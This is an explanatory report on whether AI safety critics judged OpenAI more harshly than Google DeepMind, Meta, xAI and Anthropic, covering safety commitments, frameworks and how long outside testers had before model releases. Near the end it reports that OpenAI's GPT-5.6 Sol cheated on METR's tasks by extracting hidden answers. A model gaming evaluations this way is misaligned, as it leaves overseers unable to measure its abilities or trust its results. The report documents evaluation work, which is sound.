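# Whether safety critics held OpenAI to a stricter standard than other frontier developers

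## The companies, their safety documents and their critics

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of a handful of frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Researchers, campaigners, writers and former employees publicly judge how these companies handle severe risks, mainly AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out large cyberattacks or escapes human control. Some people accuse these safety critics of a double standard, saying they condemn OpenAI for things that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic also did. Checking this accusation requires knowing something about the five companies, the documents that critics treat as evidence, and what each company promised.

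### The five developers

**OpenAI** began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 and in October 2025 converted it into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares. According to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), a special class of share lets the foundation control the board even if it sells that stake. In June 2026 the company took a first step towards a stock market listing (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 he signed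 a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

**Google DeepMind** started in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014, so it has no outside shareholders of its own. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder, called AI his number one risk for the century. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, signed the 2023 extinction statement.

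**Meta**, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run an AI laboratory since 2013. Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares with extra votes. For several years Meta let anyone download the weights of its main models (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a company cannot take back once released. Zuckerberg did not sign the extinction statement. In his 2026 statement *The Future is for Everyone*, he grants that superintelligence will bring unusually large challenges, but finds it surprising that so many AI developers talk of doom, and looks to a balance of power for safety. However, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, from April 2026, described security and user protections as more important than ever.

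Musk announced **xAI**, his AI company, less than four months after signing a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. It merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, according to Moon (2026) in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Most of the events relevant to this report happened under the old name. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. He also says his company needs to build powerful AI before others do, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason.

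**Anthropic**'s seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that would more clearly put safety first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It too is a public benefit corporation. It went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signed the extinction statement and in 2025 put the chance that AI turns out very badly at 25 percent. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control.

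### What critics read

Outsiders rarely see a frontier model before its release, and they are not present when the company decides to release it. They rely on what the company publishes and what it lets other people test.

A **system card**, which Google and some others call a model card, is a report published with a model that describes its safety tests and known risks. A full one covers how much the model helps with tasks such as hacking or growing a pathogen, what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave, and which safeguards the company added. Critics look at both the contents and the publication date. If the card comes out weeks after the model's public release, people using the model in the meantime have to trust the company's testing without seeing the report. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, makes this kind of criticism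 about one Google model. A late card is weaker evidence about the testing itself. In that case, Google told reporters that it had run internal tests before the release.

A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to try it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks usually consist of if-then rules. The company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It lists the safeguards that must be in place once a model crosses the threshold, and tests each new model against it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back, or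 at least says that it may. Critics value frameworks because they turn general concern into commitments that a company can be seen to keep or break. Critics can also compare old and new versions to see what the company has removed. The obvious weakness is that the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, and can rewrite the policy.

An **external evaluation** is a test of the model by an outside body. The usual testers are METR, Apollo Research (which looks for deception and scheming by models) and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These testers do not sell the model, so critics give their findings more weight than the company's own. But the company decides whether they get access, for how long, and whether they can test a version of the model without its safeguards. A short test may find little simply because it was short, so critics ask how many days the testers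 had as well as what they found.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Before any law required these documents, governments obtained voluntary promises about them from companies. Critics often accuse a company of breaking its promises, so the exact wording of those promises matters.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, printed in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) for all major public releases of new models within scope. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new release within scope, but set no deadline for doing so. Each report should include the model's safety evaluations (including those of dangerous capabilities, as far as the company could responsibly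 disclose them), its important limitations, its effects on matters such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

Where the commitments mention particular models, only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" are within scope. The examples given of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, immediately pointed out that this left out every system no better than GPT-4. The wording also doesn't specify whether "current" changes over time. If the frontier stays fixed at July 2023, nearly every flagship model of the past two years falls within scope. If it moves, a company has to report only when its model surpasses everyone else's, not when it catches up. Critics who accuse a company that has only caught up of breaking the White House promise are therefore relying on the fixed reading, even if they don't say so.

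Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, as listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The text for this second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope by comparing models with the most advanced model of the company making the promise, which makes it much harder for a company's models to fall outside the commitments. Of the five developers, the four that made White House promises had all signed the narrower July text.

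The fifth company, xAI, did not sign the White House's voluntary commitments. Musk had announced it only nine days before the July 2023 ceremony, but it also did not join when more companies signed that September, or in July 2024, when Apple became the last to sign. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen signatories on their public conduct, so their results do not include xAI. They also note that the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

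xAI did sign the next set. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with sixteen companies. All five developers are on the list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), together with Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Other organisations joined by February 2025, as the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records.

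The main promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories undertook to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would raise the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They would also explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

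The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it applies to a company that only equals the leader. Signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, which includes publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations. xAI therefore took on a reporting duty in 2024, though it was a single clause and less detailed than the White House version.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Safety framework |
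|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | July 2023, as Google | May 2024, as Google | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework |
| xAI | Did not sign | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the Seoul announcement, as METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Meta and xAI published theirs afterwards. METR's index of the published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published one when METR compiled it. METR adds that it does not endorse the documents it lists.

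The White House signatories meant their promises to last until regulation covered much the same ground, and some of it now does:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish safety frameworks, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027.
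- Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not.

Most of the conduct in dispute came before these dates, when a company that published nothing broke a promise at most.

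### The critics

No organisation speaks for the safety critics, and they disagree about a good deal, including whether anyone should be building frontier models at all.

Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants a halt to the training of the most powerful systems, write for the public and legislators, and say bluntly that a company has violated its commitments. Evaluators such as METR are more guarded because they need the companies' cooperation to do their work, but they still publish awkward findings. METR recently reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Academics such as Wang and colleagues build scoring schemes and apply them to many companies at once. Other critics write on forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where they post long, detailed critiques of a system card within days of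 its release and company employees sometimes reply.

Former employees know the most about how a company works inside, and often have the strongest feelings about it. Many of the best known left OpenAI, but Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", ABC News reported.

Some of OpenAI's critics work for its rivals. Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities when he left in May 2024, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the extinction statement, and he welcomed the Seoul commitments as safety adviser to xAI. Musk has sued OpenAI while running a competitor. They may well be right about OpenAI, but they have a reason to scrutinize it more closely than their own companies.

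A critic applied two standards only if they judged similar conduct by different companies differently. Because the critics are so varied, harsh criticism of OpenAI from some and silence about Meta from others do not show that any of them did this.

Much of the hostility to OpenAI among these groups dates from the following events:

- **17 November 2023.** OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.
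- **14 to 17 May 2024.** Ilya Sutskever and Leike resigned. They led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people and to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured. OpenAI dissolved the team.
- **May 2024.** Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their equity if they did not sign agreements never to criticise the company.
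- **4 June 2024.** Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks.
- **July 2024.** The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, which they said illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.
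- **27 December 2024.** OpenAI set out a plan under which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 and completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.
- **October 2025.** Several small nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI made public that it had served them with subpoenas.

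## What the charge of a double standard claims

The complaint that critics are unfair to OpenAI dates back to at least December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and before most of the events that turned many critics against the company. Some of the people who made the complaint were deeply worried about AI themselves.

### The 2022 exchange

That month Rob Bensinger published an essay setting out the views of Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger also worked. MIRI had argued for years that AI more capable than people would probably kill everyone unless researchers first learned how to control it. Someone had asked Soares whether he shared his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's low opinion of OpenAI. Soares thought OpenAI was doing harm, but he thought much the same of the other laboratories, so he felt a little odd singling it out.

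His reason was that making AI more capable brought dangerous AI closer, that publishing the results brought it closer still, and that this harm outweighed everything else a laboratory did. He thought this was true of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain (which merged with DeepMind in 2023) and FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. He wanted all of them, and Anthropic, to pause.

Soares gave OpenAI credit on smaller matters. He guessed that it was much better than Google Brain and FAIR at keeping research private and secure, about level with DeepMind, and perhaps a little behind Anthropic. He also credited it with a clearer effort than Google or FAIR on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its leaders talked to their critics, and it had just published its plan for alignment, which Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to praise. Soares worried that he heard more about OpenAI's efforts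 than DeepMind's only because he spent more time in the San Francisco Bay Area, which would mean that OpenAI's closeness to its critics had improved his view of it.

One commenter agreed with all this and went further. OpenAI, the commenter wrote, was doing better than every other major laboratory except probably Anthropic and DeepMind, yet it got an unfair amount of flak compared with Google Brain, FAIR or startups such as Adept and Cohere. The commenter suggested three causes:

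- OpenAI was at the cutting edge of AI research.
- The community of people worried about AI saw a lot of it, because its offices were nearby and many of its employees moved in the same social circles.
- It talked publicly about alignment while other organisations did not even acknowledge the problem, which made it "a heretic rather than an infidel". People are often angrier with someone who shares their faith and strays from it than with someone who never believed.

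Another commenter doubted that the treatment was unfair. The commenter thought that being at the cutting edge was obviously a good reason to focus on OpenAI. On visibility, the commenter argued that people who knew the company well were best placed to criticise it, so perhaps they had a duty to. OpenAI was also arguably gaining some goodwill from its association with them, which the commenter compared to the case of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a celebrated donor to the same community until the exchange collapsed that November.

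The reply to the heresy argument was that OpenAI liked to talk about its alignment work but not about that work's shortcomings. It had made employees sign agreements not to disparage it, so members of the alignment team who left could not say exactly why. A company that only praises its safety work might do more harm than one that says nothing, because it gives people a false sense of security.

Neither commenter denied that OpenAI got more criticism than Google Brain, or that Google Brain was doing less about safety. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's position and its public talk of alignment justified the extra criticism.

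### Later versions of the complaint

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had spent about twelve years trying to reduce the risk of human extinction, made the complaint more forcefully in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), writing that the world was vilifying OpenAI too much. He thought critics were "over-targeting" OpenAI because its products and public statements were available to everyone, which made it easy to criticise. He feared that other companies would learn to say less. He had nonetheless signed the open letter calling for a pause, and he wanted the government to ban Microsoft from training large models at all. In his view, OpenAI had done about what its announcements had led him to expect, though he sympathised with people who had expected something else.

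Critch was reporting an impression and did not compare what particular critics had said about OpenAI and its rivals. His worry about secrecy would also apply if the criticism were fair, since a company can learn to keep quiet from accurate criticism too.

Other defenders of OpenAI have made complaints that sound similar but don't allege a double standard. Calvin French-Owen worked there for just over a year, during which its staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000, according to Simon Willison's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). French-Owen wrote on leaving that safety mattered more inside the company than readers of LessWrong might guess. He added that the work he saw dealt more with practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than with AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. This may show that some critics were misinformed about OpenAI, but it doesn't show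 that they were better informed about Google or kinder to it.

An OpenAI employee objected on LessWrong that many critiques of both OpenAI and Anthropic rest on naive views of the world. That is a complaint that the standard is too high for everyone, which is nearly the opposite of charging critics with a double standard.

OpenAI itself questioned its critics' motives in 2025, asking who was funding them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, responded in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that much of the safety community is quite critical of xAI too.

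### The charge as an argument

Put as an argument, the charge has three premises:

1. Other frontier developers behaved as OpenAI did, or worse.
2. Safety critics nonetheless treated OpenAI more harshly.
3. No relevant difference between OpenAI and the others justified the harsher treatment.

The charge needs all three premises. If OpenAI behaved worse, harsher criticism would be expected. If critics were equally hard on everyone, OpenAI has no special cause for complaint. And if there was a good reason to treat OpenAI differently, the difference in standards was not unfair. Steinhauser's answer conflicts with the second premise, and the reply to the 2022 comment conflicts with the third.

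The first premise is hard to establish because whether two companies did the same thing can depend on how detailed the description is. OpenAI's agreements with departing employees barred statements to any third party "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that tried to identify which former employees were free to speak, counted only seven people who had publicly reported that the terms did not bind them. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements, and backed away from them after the outcry over OpenAI's.

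Both companies restricted what former staff could say about them. However, OpenAI's terms put at risk shares that people had already earned, whereas severance is usually extra money offered to departing staff. OpenAI's defenders will want to compare "non-disparagement agreements", while its critics will want to compare "threats to take back earned pay". Both descriptions are accurate, so it is more honest to choose one before checking which company comes out worse.

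### Four meanings of "stricter"

The second premise is vague for a different reason. A critic can be stricter with OpenAI in at least four ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

The mildest form of double standard is to pay OpenAI **more attention**. A critic might write about OpenAI every week and about Meta twice a year while judging both by the same rule. This still distorts the picture. Suppose two companies each make twenty mistakes in a year, and critics examine half of what the first does and a tenth of what the second does. They will find about ten mistakes at the first and two at the second. A reader who counts complaints will think the first company is five times worse, even though every complaint was fair.

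A critic can also give **a harsher verdict on the same act**, which is what most people mean by a double standard. Even then, the critic may be applying the same rules to both companies. If OpenAI and xAI had each released a world-leading model in January 2024 without a safety report, a critic could have faulted both for failing to inform the public about a dangerous product. The critic could also have faulted OpenAI for breaking its word, because by then it had made its White House promise to publish such reports, while xAI had promised nothing.

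A critic who excused xAI entirely because it had never promised anything would be applying a double standard, since the public is no better informed about xAI's model than about OpenAI's. So would a critic who remembers only OpenAI's promises. After Seoul, all five developers had made some promise about reporting, so a critic of a later missing report cannot treat OpenAI as the only one that did.

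The third way is to set **a higher bar for approval**. Suppose a critic praises Meta for publishing a thin safety framework and scolds OpenAI for publishing a fuller one with gaps in it. This may well encourage the weaker company, but anyone who reads the critic to find out which company is safer will get the wrong answer. MIRI avoided this in 2022, when Soares and Yudkowsky thought it was great that OpenAI had published its plan and said they wanted DeepMind and Anthropic to do the same.

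Finally, a critic can call for **a heavier sanction**. In 2021 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why readers who feared AI were not doing more about OpenAI, and listed possible steps. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, could stop funding it. Career advisers could stop listing its non-safety jobs. Microsoft's employees could organise against supplying OpenAI with money and computing power, and other laboratories could refuse to hire anyone who stayed in a non-safety job there. The writer claimed to be asking only why nobody was advocating these steps.

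As far as the surviving discussion shows, nobody drew up a list like that for Google Brain, perhaps because critics had less leverage over it. A foundation can stop giving grants to a laboratory it has funded, but it can't do much to a division of Google. Critics may therefore press hardest on the company they are most likely to influence, even if they think another is just as bad. That would be unequal treatment, and OpenAI could reasonably resent it, but it would not prove that the critics judged its conduct more severely.

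### Grading on a curve

Many exchanges about OpenAI go wrong because one side is ranking companies and the other is asking whether any of them is safe enough. A comparative grade measures a company against its rivals, while an absolute grade measures it against a fixed requirement, such as being able to control the systems it builds. Commenters on Bensinger's essay put the difference as "reality doesn't grade on a curve". If avoiding a catastrophe takes a certain amount of care, being more careful than Meta doesn't help a company that falls short of that amount.

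The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, published a safety index in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI led the field on risk assessment, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). One could truthfully say both that OpenAI was among the three best companies and that its safety work was mediocre.

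Pointing out that other developers are worse is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI is the most reckless company, but not to the claim that it is too reckless. When Jacob Hilton, then an employee, defended the company in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in 2022, one commenter complained that nobody there had publicly explained why its training methods would be enough to build systems that could safely solve alignment. OpenAI's post on the subject used the words "we believe" four times and never gave the reasons. Pointing out that Meta had explained even less would not have answered the complaint.

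A critic with an absolute standard could still be guilty of the charge, though, by applying that standard only to OpenAI. Soares didn't do this, since he applied the same verdict to DeepMind, Google Brain and FAIR and asked all of them to stop. He was reluctant to single out OpenAI because he noticed that he had been asked about one company and his answer applied to all of them.

A rival's conduct can matter in one way even to an absolute judgement. If a model already on the market gives a novice a great deal of help with a weapon, another equally helpful model may add little danger. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, say in their safety frameworks that they consider this. Used this way, "others are worse" supports a claim that releasing the new model adds little risk, and that claim could be false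 even when the rival's safeguards really are weaker.

People also disagree about where to set the absolute standard, mostly because they disagree about how likely disaster is. When the OpenAI employee called the critiques naive, another LessWrong user replied that someone who thinks the risk is high can't accept compromises that look realistic to someone who thinks it is low. The two users could agree on every fact about OpenAI and Anthropic and still disagree about whether either company deserves approval.

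Comparative grades can also change quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a role reversal, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic replied that its own commitment to safety had not changed. A critic who ranks the companies should have moved OpenAI up that week, but a critic with a fixed standard also had to weigh Altman's statement that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing various degrees of misalignment, and the fact that the company was rewriting the framework it had just applied.

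### Rivals or the past

Some of OpenAI's best-informed critics judge it against its own earlier conduct. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research there, objected in March 2025 to how the company was describing its 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, but now attributed that caution to an outdated idea of how advanced AI would arrive. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage said that this idea had not motivated the staged release and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care at the time. He feared the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would release models unless someone could show an immediate danger.

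Brundage's complaint is that OpenAI once knew better, so what Google or Meta did with their language models is not relevant to it. Years earlier, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar comparison with OpenAI's past, in reply to another commenter who had asked whether Google Brain, which published far more papers than OpenAI, had a safety team at all. The reply said that DeepMind was also a concern, but that OpenAI had changed more dramatically by restructuring around profit, losing many of its safety and policy staff, and acquiring new leaders.

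Judging companies against their own past is hard on those that start well. If one company's care drops from nine out of ten to six while another's rises from three to four, a critic who looks only at the change will criticize the first and praize the second, even though the first is still more careful. This is consistent if the critic judges every company by its own past. It becomes a double standard if the critic compares OpenAI with its past but compares every other company with the worst in the industry. Critics can do this without intending to, because people who remember OpenAI's early years will naturally compare it with its past, and few of them remember xAI's early years.

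OpenAI's own staff compare developers with their rivals when it helps their argument. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes him naming Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that usually publish one. Anyone who accepts this appeal to industry norms should also accept it against OpenAI when it leaves out a card that its rivals would have published.

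### Evidence for and against each premise

Useful evidence for testing the first premise is dated conduct on the same matter: how many days testers had with comparable models, when each company published its reports, and what each removed from its framework. The premise is stronger where rivals did as badly as OpenAI or worse than where only OpenAI fell short, which weakens it, so it may well hold for some kinds of conduct and fail for others. Dates matter because norms changed quickly, and a missing report in early 2023 is not equivalent to one in 2025.

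Testing the second premise requires comparing the same critic's judgements of several companies. Counting articles measures only attention. The best cases are those in which several companies did nearly the same thing within a few months and the same people commented on each. It supports the premise if a critic condemned OpenAI and excused the rest, and counts against it if the critic used much the same words about all of them, even if most of that critic's other writing is about OpenAI. Scorecards also help when their makers publish the criteria, although criteria that are applied evenly can still favour one company.

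A difference satisfies the third premise's critics only if it is real, it existed when they made the judgement, and they are willing to treat any other company that shares it the same way. Someone who says that OpenAI deserves more scrutiny because it is ahead should shift that scrutiny to whichever company overtakes it. The difference must also justify the particular kind of strictness. OpenAI's lead might explain why a critic read its system card before Google's, but not why the same critic called a three-week delay outrageous at OpenAI and understandable at Google.

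## How long outsiders had to test models before release

The most widely repeated complaint about OpenAI's safety testing comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023. One tester called the cut "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more careful, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

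The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether its models could be misused, for example to help make biological weapons. These checks can involve fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model further on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, instead of the model it released to the public.

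OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up the work and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and published its methods.

The comparison with GPT-4 was damaging because the length of its testing had apparently mattered. According to Windows Central, one person told the Financial Times that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a one-week test could easily have missed them. But the Financial Times was comparing OpenAI's recent testing with OpenAI's earlier testing, and its report doesn't show whether other companies gave testers more time.

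### The disclosed windows

Companies sometimes state in a system card how long an outside evaluator had with a model before release, and evaluators sometimes state it in their own reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these statements up to April 2026 and quotes the relevant passages. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The findings call for some caution because Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies being compared.

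Most entries in the table come from that list. The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from the Financial Times' sources, since OpenAI's system card shows only that the company began recruiting testers in August 2022. The last column gives a generous count of the business days in each testing period.

| Released | Model | Outside tester | Window before release | Business days, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
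| March 2023 | OpenAI GPT-4 | Various experts | Six months | About 130 |
| February 2024 | Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Unclear |
| May 2024 | OpenAI GPT-4o | Various experts | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | About 50 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | 5 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
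| March 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | UK AI Security Institute | None | 0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 11 or 15 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week | 5 |
| November 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
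| November 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | None | 0 |

The fairest comparison is from February 2025, when METR had about a week for GPT-4.5 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. OpenAI later gave METR two to three weeks with several models, while the longest window in the table for an Anthropic model is eight days. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". These later comparisons are less exact because the testers differ, and METR's tests of a model's ability to work alone may need more time than the UK institute's tests. Still, nothing in the table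 suggests that OpenAI gave outsiders less time than Anthropic did.

Google did worse on one important model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it in March 2025. The model card for that release was also late. Google later mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.

miclchen's list includes only models with a stated or approximate testing period, and none are from Meta or xAI. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have provided access to models. Meta joined Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in an early-2026 exercise that examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that this exercise did not follow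 the schedule of public releases. xAI's provision of access and Meta's participation therefore don't show how many days outsiders had to test either company's models before release.

For models released since the summer of 2026, who got access is easier to compare than how long they had it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, each in partnership with its developer. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. At about the same time, Anthropic declined to give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, though it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. METR did test the model, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records.

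### Twenty business days

These windows can be compared with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15 percent of the norm of twenty business days. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, so it would have had to hand over a version by 8 January to meet the norm. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, a period with six weekdays, or 30 percent of the norm. The UK institute's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 also included six weekdays.

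METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or 15 business days, which is 75 percent of the norm of 20. It received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 business days later. However, METR had shared its preliminary results by 1 August, and it isn't clear whether its access continued until the release. This is the longest recent window in the table, and it meets the norm only if the whole period from first checkpoint to release is counted.

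The code did not exist before July 2025, so it would be unfair to accuse a company of missing this norm before then. Even now, a small update to a well-understood model may need less time, and four weeks is a long time to hold back a finished product when rivals release new models every month or two. But both companies fell far short of the norm, Anthropic by more in the cases with a stated window, so anyone who treats 20 days as the minimum has to fault both.

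### What the number of days leaves out

Evaluators need access to the model and information about it as well as time, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the three separately. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. Deeper access lets them run different kinds of tests. With what the paper calls black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, so two weeks of it might well reveal more than two months of black-box access.

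METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which the model failed half the time. The model cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers, that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge the model's abilities.

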